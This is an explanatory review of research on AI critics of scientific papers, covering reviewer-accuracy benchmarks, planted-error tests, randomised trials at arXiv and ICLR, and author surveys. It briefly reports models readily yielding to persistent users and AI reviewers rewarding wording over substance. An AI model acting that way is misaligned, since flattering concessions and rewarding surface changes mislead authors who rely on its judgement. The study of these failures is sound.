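| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The models wrote new reviews for the benchmark, so the columns do not cover exactly the same criticisms. But a gap of 29 percentage points for GPT-5.2 is hard to explain without a difference in standards. When GPT-5.4 graded criticisms from the original study, it accepted as correct 13 that both scientists had rejected. AI wrote ten of those, and Kim and colleagues think the precise technical language made these ten persuasive.

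Authors who ask a second model to remove weak objections risk losing good ones too. In the analysis of 53 papers, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 3.3 of the 12.7 points that the three AI reviewers made about each paper. By the scientists' grades, about half of the removed points had passed all three tests, so the filter was only slightly better than deleting points at random. It worked better on human reviews, where it removed about two bad points for every good one.

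Newer models did not consistently score better on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 had higher precision than GPT-5.2 but found fewer of the humans' good criticisms (26.6%, compared with 32.3%). Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 13.9%, compared with 37.7% for its predecessor. This might reflect more cautious reporting, since GPT-5.4 found 42.3% when the limit was 15 criticisms instead of five, with no loss of precision.

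Kim and colleagues also released a free tool for authors, CMU Paper Reviewer, based on the system in their study. With GPT-5.4 and the higher limit, its precision was 95.5%, compared with 59.8% for Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview. OpenAIReview comes from a university laboratory, not OpenAI, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago researchers build a tool to help fix peer review*. The Stanford tool found slightly more of the humans' good criticisms (45.4%).

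The project's web page, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, makes the tool look better than it is by pairing a precision of 95.5% with an average of only 4.7 points per paper, although these figures come from different set-ups. The set-up with 95.5% precision averaged 7.4 points per paper, while the one that averaged 4.7 used Claude Opus 4.7 and had a precision of 71.5%. These precision figures also depend on the generous AI judge.

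The tool is meant to correct several of the weaknesses the scientists identified. It suggests a specific change for each criticism and can check whether the manuscript already acknowledges the problem. Authors can also challenge a criticism, and the AI is supposed to concede only if their reply is sound. That feature needs to be tested separately because models readily yield to persistent users.

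The study did not measure whether AI criticism improves papers. The 82 manuscripts were not revised in response to the AI reviews, and the graders judged only whether a criticism would be worth addressing. Nobody had a complete list of each paper's faults, which is why other researchers have tested AI reviewers on papers with planted errors.

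## Errors planted in papers to test AI reviewers

A researcher who plants an error in a paper, for example by making a true sentence false, knows what the error is and where it is, so they can count how often reviewers find it.

Retracted papers are hard to use as an answer key, though they may seem more natural than papers with planted errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS* that retraction notes often do not specify the error, and that the papers may contain other errors.

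Planted errors may be unlike the mistakes researchers make, and the original paper will have faults that are not in the answer key. The method also works better for testing whether reviewers catch a wrong number than whether they catch a weak analogy. Language models wrote the errors in most of these benchmarks, and they may tend to produce mistakes that other models easily notice. *SciReview* reduces this risk by having experts in each field plant the errors and explain them.

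The errors must also be detectable. The benchmark in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* kept evidence in the altered paper that contradicted each false statement. In one example, the introduction gives a 2.5-fold increase in speed, but the results still give 2.25. Two older open-weight models caught 12.1% of 145 such errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims.

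### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims. The first errors were too easy for the models to find, so Litvak wrote harder ones, often by deleting text. The table shows seven of the 11 systems tested.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Planted errors caught per 100 comments |
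|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 17 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 21 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24 |

Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review tools. All 11 systems together caught 93 errors.

These figures depend on how hard Litvak's errors were to find, so GPT-5.5 would not necessarily find 71% of the mistakes in a typical psychology paper. Litvak spot-checked the errors instead of verifying all 100 by hand, so some may not be real errors.

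All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about having reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Other omissions included a sentence explaining how the main outcome was calculated and a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needed.

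A critic can find an inserted error by checking what is on the page, but to notice a deletion it has to know what the paper should have contained. Many natural flaws in research arguments are probably omissions too, because authors leave out what they never thought about. For example, the draft on working from home might not mention how employees came to work from home, which is the fact that matters most. An author can test whether a critic notices omissions by deleting an important sentence from a copy of the draft.

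### Benchmarks in other fields

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and particle physics. One kind of error is a statement that the researchers repeated an experiment with different random seeds and reported the best-performing run. Another treats a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

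The best configuration, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 given a single prompt for the whole paper. OpenAIReview checks a paper one passage at a time, together with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the earlier text. Some of the gain may come from making more comments. In a separate test on weaker conference papers, OpenAIReview averaged 22 comments per paper with this model, compared with 7 for the single prompt.

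The best configuration caught 85% of errors in experimental design and analysis but only 47% of small changes to equations, such as a reversed sign. It caught 92% of errors in econometrics, compared with 46% in computational complexity.

One of the researchers checked 40 of the planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If that sample is representative, the system may have caught as few as 66% of the valid errors, if it also caught all the ambiguous and invalid ones, or as many as 87%, if it caught none of those.

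The similarity between 71.6% and Litvak's 71% is probably a coincidence, since the errors, papers and scoring rules all differed.

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, built another benchmark for the system that reviewed submissions to AAAI-26 by making 783 changes to 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Some changes were technical errors, while others weakened the paper's account of its contribution or its comparison with earlier work. The system ran GPT-5 through five specialised stages, then had it draft, criticise and revise a review. It caught 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt.

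The revision may have lost some good objections. The stage that assessed the paper's significance caught 53% of the planted errors about significance, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

Two people independently checked 35 of the planted errors. They agreed that 22 were worth raising in a review and that nine were too minor. A reviewer with good judgement would have left out those nine and received a lower score as a result.

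### Pooling critics

Three critics that each catch 60% of errors would together catch about 94% if they were independent, but only 60% if they all caught the same ones.

Real critics usually fall between these extremes because some errors are harder for all of them. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each critic catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each still catches 60% overall. Together they catch nearly all the easy errors but only 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall.

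The correlation between any two critics' catches in this example is about 0.38. This is fairly realistic, since Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations from 0.2 to 0.54 among six reviewers of astrophysics papers. Two of those reviewers were pools of three models each.

The next table compares the observed results of pooling with what independent critics would have achieved.

| Pool | Best member | Expected if independent | Observed |
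|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, 11 systems | 71% | More than 99.9% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, six models in OpenAIReview | 71.6% | 99.3% | 83.3% |

Pooling systems helped in both studies, but much less than it would have if the systems missed errors independently. The other systems caught 76% of the errors that the best system missed in Litvak's study, and 41% in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The difference may be because Litvak pooled more systems, or because the two studies had different kinds of errors.

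Running one model repeatedly was less useful. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs caught no additional errors, although different sampling settings might have changed that. An author who wants a second opinion would therefore probably do better to try a different model before rerunning the same one.

Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 errors, at a total cost of under $2 per paper. Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper, and the two commercial tools caught only two errors that the general-purpose models had missed. But the general-purpose models also made 3,211 comments, or about 321 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, though reading all the comments on one paper at one a minute would still take more than five hours.

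### Detection without false alarms

Litvak's 11 systems rank in the same order by number of comments as by errors caught, except that the top two swap places. This may be because better models find more real problems, but making more comments also gives a critic more chances to mention a planted error.

A critic that raised a plausible objection to every sentence could get a perfect detection score. In a paper with 300 sentences and ten planted errors, it might catch all ten, but only about 3% of its comments would concern a planted error, and the author would have to work out which ones.

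Benchmarks make this harder by requiring a comment to identify the particular error, but that requirement protects less against rote criticism of omissions. A critic that asked every author whether they had reported all their measures would have caught one of the errors that all 11 systems missed, even though it would have asked the same question about the original paper, before Litvak deleted the answer.

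Xi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that allowing more guesses raises detection rates. They planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims and asked models to list the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 included the planted error in its list 19.2% of the time when it could name three passages and 39.1% when it could name ten. Better judgement does not explain the higher score, since the model and the errors were the same.

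The false-alarm rates that Zubeldia and colleagues measured depended on the prompt. The table shows results for three prompts on astrophysics papers. Each cell gives the share of planted errors caught, then the share of flags on unaltered copies that were clearly false.

| Model | One-sentence prompt | Short checklist | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7%, 1.0% | 52.5%, 19.3% | 53.3%, 5.2% |
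| GPT-5.5 | 60.5%, 8.7% | 68.9%, 17.1% | 61.3%, 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9%, 7.0% | 20.9%, 27.3% | 37.3%, 5.6% |

Claude detected errors about as well with the short checklist as with the long instructions, but the share of its flags that were false was nearly four times as high with the checklist. The long instructions had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, where 11% to 23% of flags were false with either prompt.

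Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. These figures depend on automated checks, which may have made mistakes.

### When people check the reported errors

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for errors already in published AI papers. Their checker used GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and contradictions between text and tables, and then to remove false alarms from the list. The researchers examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%, or slightly less than one false alarm per paper.

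Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers considered 86 of them substantive, meaning they might change a result or seriously confuse a reader. So about 27% of all the reports were both correct and substantive. The checker had labelled 62 of those 86 as substantive, so an author who read only the reports with that label would have missed the other 24.

Some false alarms came from unusual notation. One paper used Z for a list of probabilities and defined it clearly, but the checker still interpreted Z as something else. Others came from converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as an error.

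This precision may not carry over to other uses. The 60 papers all came from those in which the checker had reported a potentially substantive mistake, and the checker had instructions to avoid matters of judgement, such as experimental design. It caught only 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in copies of their own papers.

When Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 2,500 published papers, it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. By the likelihood-ratio test, its objecting to a paper is therefore almost no evidence that the paper has a serious flaw. Yet most of its individual reports were probably right, because nearly every paper contains small mistakes. Authors should use such a checker to correct particular errors, not to judge the argument.

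### Does the criticism depend on the flaw?

Another way to test whether criticism is diagnostic is to compare reviews of a paper before and after adding a flaw to it. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did this with nearly 150 AI papers. In one, they changed the claim that a speech model beat certain earlier methods to say that it beat all existing models, which the experiments did not support.

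The planted flaws had no significant effect on a review's number of comments about soundness, its negativity, or its score. But a reviewer could have replaced a weak objection with one that identified the flaw without changing any of these measures. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on a review's tone or score than against reading its objections. Newer models might also do better.

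Nguyen and colleagues found a more encouraging result with real conference papers. They compared highly regarded papers with weaker ones, as judged by citations, awards and reviewers' scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 16 comments on the stronger papers and 22 on the weaker ones. In a random pair of one stronger and one weaker paper, the weaker paper received more comments 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

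The number of objections can therefore be informative even when every paper receives some. But the papers were from 2021 and 2022, so the model may have recognised the famous ones. An author also has only one draft, so they would need to know how many objections the same critic raises to comparable papers to interpret the count.

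## What authors and reviewers do after receiving AI criticism

Two large randomised experiments, one with authors and one with peer reviewers, have tested whether people act on AI criticism. In both, the criticism led some people to revise work they would otherwise have left alone. It is much harder to tell whether the revisions improved the work.

### An experiment on 31,020 preprints

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, collected papers posted in the first half of 2024 on arXiv, a site for sharing work before peer review, and randomly assigned each one to receive AI feedback or not. Authors in the treatment group got an email linking to a private page with a review of the paper, some alternative titles and a grammar check. Authors in the control group got no email. Excluding papers updated before the emails went out left 31,020 to analyse.

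Papers in the treatment group averaged 0.044 new versions over the next month, compared with 0.039 in the control group, a relative increase of 12.55% (p < 0.05). The absolute difference is 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. A rough calculation that treats revisions as independent events gives a 95% interval from almost zero to about one extra revision per 100 papers.

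This probably understates how many authors used the criticism. Many presumably never opened the email. If, hypothetically, only one in ten did, the effect on those who read the feedback would be about one extra revision per 20 papers. The emails also arrived one to five months after each paper first appeared, and some authors may have used the feedback in a journal version that they posted later or never posted. Authors who ask for criticism are probably more likely to use it than those who get it unasked.

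The effect was statistically significant only among authors and papers with fewer advantages.

| Group | Relative increase in revisions | p-value in the opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| No contacted author in a country with English as an official language | 19.9% | 0.98 |
| Papers with fewer references | 26.4% | 0.63 |
| Authors with a lower h-index (a measure of publications and citations) | 20.2% | 0.31 |
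| Authors at an earlier career stage | 18.9% | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps most where researchers have the least access to criticism. This is plausible, but a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another are weak evidence that the two groups differ. The four comparisons also overlap, since early-career authors tend to have a low h-index. Revising more is only good if the criticism was right, and inexperienced authors may revise more because they need the advice more or because they are worse at recognising mistaken criticism.

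Another problem is that the control group received no email. Any email about a paper might remind its authors to post a revision they had already prepared. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but thought authors would dismiss it as spam. They doubt that attention explains the whole effect, partly because the treatment also increased authors' later use of AI. But an email that demonstrates an AI tool could encourage authors to try one even if they ignore the criticism. A better control would have been an email linking to only the grammar check and alternative titles, which would also have shown whether the review itself had any effect.

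In an exploratory analysis, Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions of revised papers. Surface edits, such as language and formatting fixes, were about equally common in the two groups. The treatment group seemed to make more substantive edits, such as those about ethics and novelty, but the researchers describe this only as a directional increase. An edit about novelty could also range from a proper comparison with earlier work to a bolder claim to be first.

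The study did not measure whether the revised papers were better.

### Criticising the reviewers

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave peer reviewers at ICLR 2025 AI criticism of their reviews. About an hour after a review was submitted, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could post private comments on it. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed any that were inaccurate or nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the rest. The system commented only on vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and did not suggest new criticisms.

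Unlike many simulated critics, this system could leave a review without comment. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback, and the system classified 2,692 of them as not needing any. Another 829 received none because the comments generated for them failed automated quality checks.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out selected reviews that received no feedback because they were already good. Even if none of those reviews were updated, the rate across all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly had an effect. The effect was also much larger than in the arXiv experiment, perhaps because the reviewers were still working on their reviews and the comments appeared where they were working.

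Three of the published examples show how much an "update" can vary. One reviewer had complained that some theorems relied on a strong assumption. The reviewer answered the system's question about why that was a problem by citing two earlier papers, one of which had analysed the method without the assumption. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. After reading in the AI feedback that the paper already reported this for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. A third had objected that a paper on image classification left out other visual tasks, and pasted in two questions that the system had written as an illustration.

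The first reviewer supplied knowledge that the system lacked. The second may have clarified their original meaning, or may have made a new demand in place of a question that the paper had already answered. The third had authors answer questions that a machine wrote, though the authors probably thought a human had written them.

In a blind comparison of the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89 times. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar's post on the conference's blog, describes this as an improvement in 89% of cases. But all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, whereas most reviewers who got feedback changed nothing.

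The raters may also have favoured length. Reviewers who updated after feedback added 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that longer reviews bias the people who evaluate them. The raters compared reviews on clarity, specificity and usefulness to authors, so they may not have detected whether a criticism was correct. A false objection can look better on these criteria when the reviewer adds detail.

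The feedback had small effects on the rest of the review process. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been in the feedback group, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none, not a significant difference. The system was meant to make reviews clearer, and there was no reason to expect it to shift decisions either way, so the similar acceptance rates don't count against it. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* measures review quality more directly, because area chairs, who oversee reviewers, assess each review without knowing what guidance the reviewer had on using a language model.

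### Why reviewers ignored the feedback

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine. Of those surveyed, 29 said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial. The volunteers were therefore probably more engaged than most reviewers.

Even these people were lukewarm. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, they gave the feedback 4.24 for usefulness and 3.88 for constructiveness, neither significantly different from neutral. They were slightly willing to use such a tool again (4.49).

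The most common complaint in the interviews was that the comments were generic. One reviewer called them "very generic, nothing valuable", and another compared them to a checklist. The AI told someone who had asked for an extra experiment, and explained why, to also ask the authors why they hadn't done it. Several people added material, but not always much. One said a review grew from about 200 words to 250, with two or three sentences based on the AI's comments. Another said, "Some language changes, but not my decisions."

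Chen and colleagues point out that reviewers wanted help with the hard parts of reviewing, such as placing a paper in its field, while the tool mostly helped them express judgements they had already made. Reviewers could therefore agree that their reviews had improved and still not find the tool useful. In the group experiments, by contrast, people liked a facilitator that did not measurably help them.

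Timing also mattered. One reviewer, who compared the AI to a critic, complained, "I've already finished my draft." An author who asks for objections the night before a deadline may feel the same way, and would probably be more willing to change the argument while it was still an outline.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (correlation −0.30, p = 0.037). This fits the pattern in the arXiv experiment, but Chen and colleagues tested several background factors and only this one predicted who revised, so the correlation could be due to chance. If it is real, experienced reviewers may have had less to fix or been too confident to look for problems.

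### Authors who asked for criticism

Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback before they submit a paper. It divides the paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and combines the results into one report. Google offered it in November 2025 to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and in January 2026 to authors submitting to ICML, a large machine-learning conference. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results on the tool.

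| Answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Paper became clearer or more readable | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Tool found a significant gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | – | 31% |

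The last two rows are the most informative, because spending hours on a proof or running an experiment just before a deadline suggests that the author took the criticism seriously, while saying that feedback was helpful takes almost no effort. One STOC author said the tool found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". The criticism evidently improved the argument, since the authors fixed the bug, though they had to change and add seven or eight pages of technical material to do so.

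Other evidence makes such reports believable. Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 29 errors in proofs and equations that had led to corrections or retractions of mathematics and computer science papers. The tool found 26, while a single request to the same model found 16. But the tool used a newer model in this test than in the conference pilots, and the test did not count false alarms. The errors were also already public, so the model's training data might have included some of them.

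The fourth row suggests that false alarms were common. At STOC, 44% of respondents did not say that the feedback was mostly grounded, yet nearly everyone found it helpful. These answers are compatible because a theorist can check an alleged mistake in a proof, and finding one fatal bug makes up for a lot of wasted checking. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors filtered out the tool's errors because they were experts in their fields. Authors whose arguments rest on judgement instead of proof may find this harder.

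*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, specifies that the 35.4% figure for ICML covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% figure only authors whose papers had experimental results. It also reports that 73.3% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, well below the 90.7% in the table. The reason for the difference is unclear, though the retrospective reports 869 responses and the later paper 733.

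The survey drew 869 responses from a pool of about 4,500 papers, a response rate of roughly 19% if each paper had one respondent. People with a dramatic story had more reason to answer, so the 31% who reported running a new experiment is likely to be an overestimate. If nobody who ignored the survey ran one, the true share would be about 6%, though it is probably a good deal higher than that. Authors had also chosen to use the tool, and the people reporting the results had built it or organised the conference.

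The lack of a comparison group may be a bigger problem. Authors polish their papers in the last week before a deadline anyway, and they might have found some of the same gaps by asking an ordinary chatbot or rereading the proof.

NeurIPS and ICLR have since offered the tool to their own authors. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues write in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that 54.4% of NeurIPS respondents "reported an improvement in performance". It is unclear whether this means the paper's performance or the tool's.

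### Authors who got an AI review anyway

At AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers that entered full review received a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas and colleagues, who had also tested the system on planted errors, surveyed authors and programme committee members, who review the papers and recommend decisions.

Of all respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Only committee members answered the questions comparing AI reviews with human ones. Of these members, 49.4% said the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 46.6% said it had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. The scientists who graded individual criticisms also found that an AI review can do both.

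Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Authors were split on whether it raised important points that the human reviews had omitted (34.4% agreed and 37.6% disagreed).

Most of the survey's 5,834 responses were about human reviews. Only 2,009 were about AI reviews, and 575 of those came from authors, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Most of the respondents behind the 53.9% figure were committee members, who were judging criticism of somebody else's work. Authors can therefore learn only a little from this figure about how useful the criticism will be to them.

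Authors favoured the AI reviews over the human ones more strongly than committee members did. This may be partly because the AI reviews came without scores or recommendations. A human reviewer who made the same criticisms could also get the paper rejected, so authors had more reason to resent the human reviewer.

### Twenty old drafts

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool with 200 simulated reviewers for computer architecture papers, one for each combination of ten subfields and twenty personas. For each draft, the tool separately runs the ten most relevant reviewers, using no persona twice. It then groups similar comments and ranks the groups by how many personas raised the point and how serious they rated it.

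The test compared the AI's comments on 20 of Wu's past submissions, from 12 projects, with what human reviewers had said at the time. With Claude Opus 4.7, the tool matched an average of 85% of the human concerns per paper, and 139 of the 145 that the human reviews treated as major. It produced an average of 94 comments per paper, which it condensed into 29 groups. About 29 of the 94 comments matched nothing that a human had said.

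The 85% is probably too high. The model that wrote the comments also judged the matches, and a "partial" match, such as a related angle on the same point, counted as a success. With 94 comments to choose from, many human concerns will resemble at least one. One could test this by matching each paper's human reviews against the AI comments on a different paper. If 50% still matched, the 85% would be much less impressive. Wu also did not compare the personas with a neutral prompt.

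The ranking is more promising for authors, who could read the first ten groups and skip the rest. Those ten covered 56% of the human concerns the tool had matched, compared with 28% for ten random groups.

Despite its title, the study can't show whether AI review improves drafts. Wu ran the tool in May 2026 on papers whose submission history went back as far as seven years, so the authors had revised them without seeing its comments. But the old drafts can still be used to test whether the criticism depends on the flaws. One project went through four submissions before a conference accepted it. The tool labelled 43% of its comments on the first version as major and 39% of those on the accepted version. With about 94 comments per paper, that is a drop from roughly 40 major comments to 37. In another project the share fell from 41% to 38%.

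The accepted versions were probably much better after several rounds of human review, but the tool's comments barely reflected this. They had little room to, because each persona had to make between five and ten comments. The personas' overall recommendations were a bit more informative, since accepted papers scored higher on average than rejected ones. However, the average recommendation was negative for 19 of the 20 papers, so an author who kept revising until it turned positive might never submit.

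### Real repairs, or writing to please the AI

Authors who revise after AI criticism may be fixing real faults, or they may only be changing the paper until an AI reader has no more objections. Either would lead to more revisions, so the arXiv experiment's main result does not show which is happening. Considering what the authors had to gain helps distinguish the two.

In that experiment, authors had very little reason to please the AI, because it would never see the new version and nobody else would see its comments. The Google pilots also kept the feedback private, and NeurIPS and ICLR allow only one run per paper. So authors who rewrote seven pages or ran new experiments were probably persuaded that something was wrong, or worried that a reviewer would think so.

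In *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues advise authors that even a suggestion they disagree with can be useful, because they may be able to add a justification that "preempts certain reviewers' comments". This is good advice if the justification answers a question readers would have, but following it can also fill a paper with defences against objections that no sensible reader would raise.

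Authors have increasing reason to expect AI readers as well as human ones. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers because 506 reviewers linked to them had broken its rules on using language models. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. Some respondents at AAAI-26 worried that authors would optimise papers for AI preferences instead of scientific quality.

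Authors can, in principle, use repeated feedback to push a paper towards a better assessment. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records, including controlled studies in which AI reviewers' judgements shifted although the scientific evidence had not improved. But a higher score for the same content does not prove manipulation, because the new version might be clearer.

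A simple model shows why repetition is risky. Suppose an author asks an AI to score many versions of a draft and keeps the best. Each score is the version's real quality, q, plus the AI's own taste, e. If q and e vary independently and follow normal distributions, then on average

gain in quality = gain in score × Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(e)]

where Var is the variance across versions. If the standard deviation of taste is twice that of quality, only a fifth of the apparent improvement is real. Late revisions are especially likely to be like this, since they change the wording a good deal and the argument very little. Checking with a second model would remove only part of the problem, because AI reviewers share many of the same tastes.

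An author can write to please a critic without meaning to. Suppose a critic of the working-from-home draft points out that less productive employees may have chosen to stay at home. The author adds a sentence acknowledging this but leaves the conclusion alone. The critic may well be satisfied, and readers are slightly better informed, but the survey still doesn't support the claim that working from home makes people less productive. To fix the problem, the author would have to weaken that claim or find data on how employees came to work from home. The author can check by asking what the paper now concludes that it didn't before.

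On balance, the evidence suggests that authors make real repairs when a fault is easy to verify, such as a broken proof or a missing experiment. There is very little evidence either way about their other changes. In the arXiv experiment, a detector estimated how much AI-written text appeared in later abstracts by authors whose earlier papers showed little sign of AI writing. The estimate was 15.0% for those who had received AI feedback and 14.2% for those who had not. The detector is noisy, but the feedback seems to have made authors slightly more likely to let AI write for them, a mildly worrying effect with no obvious connection to fixing arguments.

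Conferences could settle much of this by giving out access to a tool by lottery. With 4,500 papers split evenly and a quarter of them accepted, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.6 percentage points in the acceptance rate. Because a paper can please reviewers and be accepted without being better, the organisers would also need experts to compare the drafts from before and after the feedback, without knowing which was which, and to check whether the specific faults were gone. If AI reviewers' scores rose but the experts saw no improvement, authors would have been revising to please the AI.

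## Criticism of philosophical and AI safety arguments

Researchers can check a simulated critic against the truth when it debates questions with known answers or reviews papers with planted errors. They can't do this for arguments about whether utilitarianism is correct or whether future AI systems will try to deceive their developers, because nobody knows the answers. Authors also have difficulty judging a critic's objections to such arguments, since a philosopher can usually test an objection only by thinking of more arguments, which may be no more reliable than the objection. Models may also be worse at this kind of criticism, because developers train them heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

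*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if it has no accessible answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this description, and so do many questions about the risks of AI.

### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues propose rating criticisms of a position without first deciding whether the position is true. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that its trouble with infinite amounts of value is a sensible objection, and that the objection is nearly irrelevant if the defender was only talking about finite cases.

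The researchers collected 951 critiques of 442 positions in areas such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of them by hand, and five other people rated smaller numbers. The ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
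| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader can work out what the critique means, after some effort |
| Dead weight | What proportion of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |

Raters also record whether the critique sticks to a single issue. They give it an overall score by multiplying strength by centrality, then adjusting for insight, clarity and errors.

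The product has a natural meaning. Suppose a reader is initially certain of the position. A critique of strength s lowers their confidence in the attacked claims from 1 to 1 − s. If those claims are false, confidence in the position should be 1 − c, where c is the centrality. The reader's new confidence in the position is therefore

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (1 − c) = 1 − sc

A critique with strength 0.5 and centrality 0.5 should leave this reader 75% sure.

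Multiplying centrality by strength also removes an ambiguity, because raters often can't tell whether a critique is a weak attack on something important or a strong attack on something minor. One position in the dataset recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. One critique was that voters still have to think strategically. One rater gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

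Pseudo-dissent scores poorly on these scales. A critique generally scores zero if its only point is that a position's claims are unjustified. The same is true if its only point is that a policy could have other, unspecified downsides, since anyone who favours the policy already knows that. Reporting that most philosophers disagree does not make a critique stronger.

A critique that is nine-tenths wrong but contains one good argument generally gets the same product of strength and centrality scores as if it had made only that argument. The false alarms lower its correctness score and probably its overall score, so an author who cares about the time they waste should look at those scores as well as the product.

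### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that premises describing how things are can never establish what anyone ought to do. This is the is-ought gap, and one position in the dataset claims to bridge it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises appear to be purely descriptive. Premise 1 contains the word "ought", but only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks. It could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations, just as "Aunt Dahlia believes it is raining" can be true on a dry day. Three experts gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to the tempting critique that the argument doesn't bridge the gap because premise 1 already contains an "ought".

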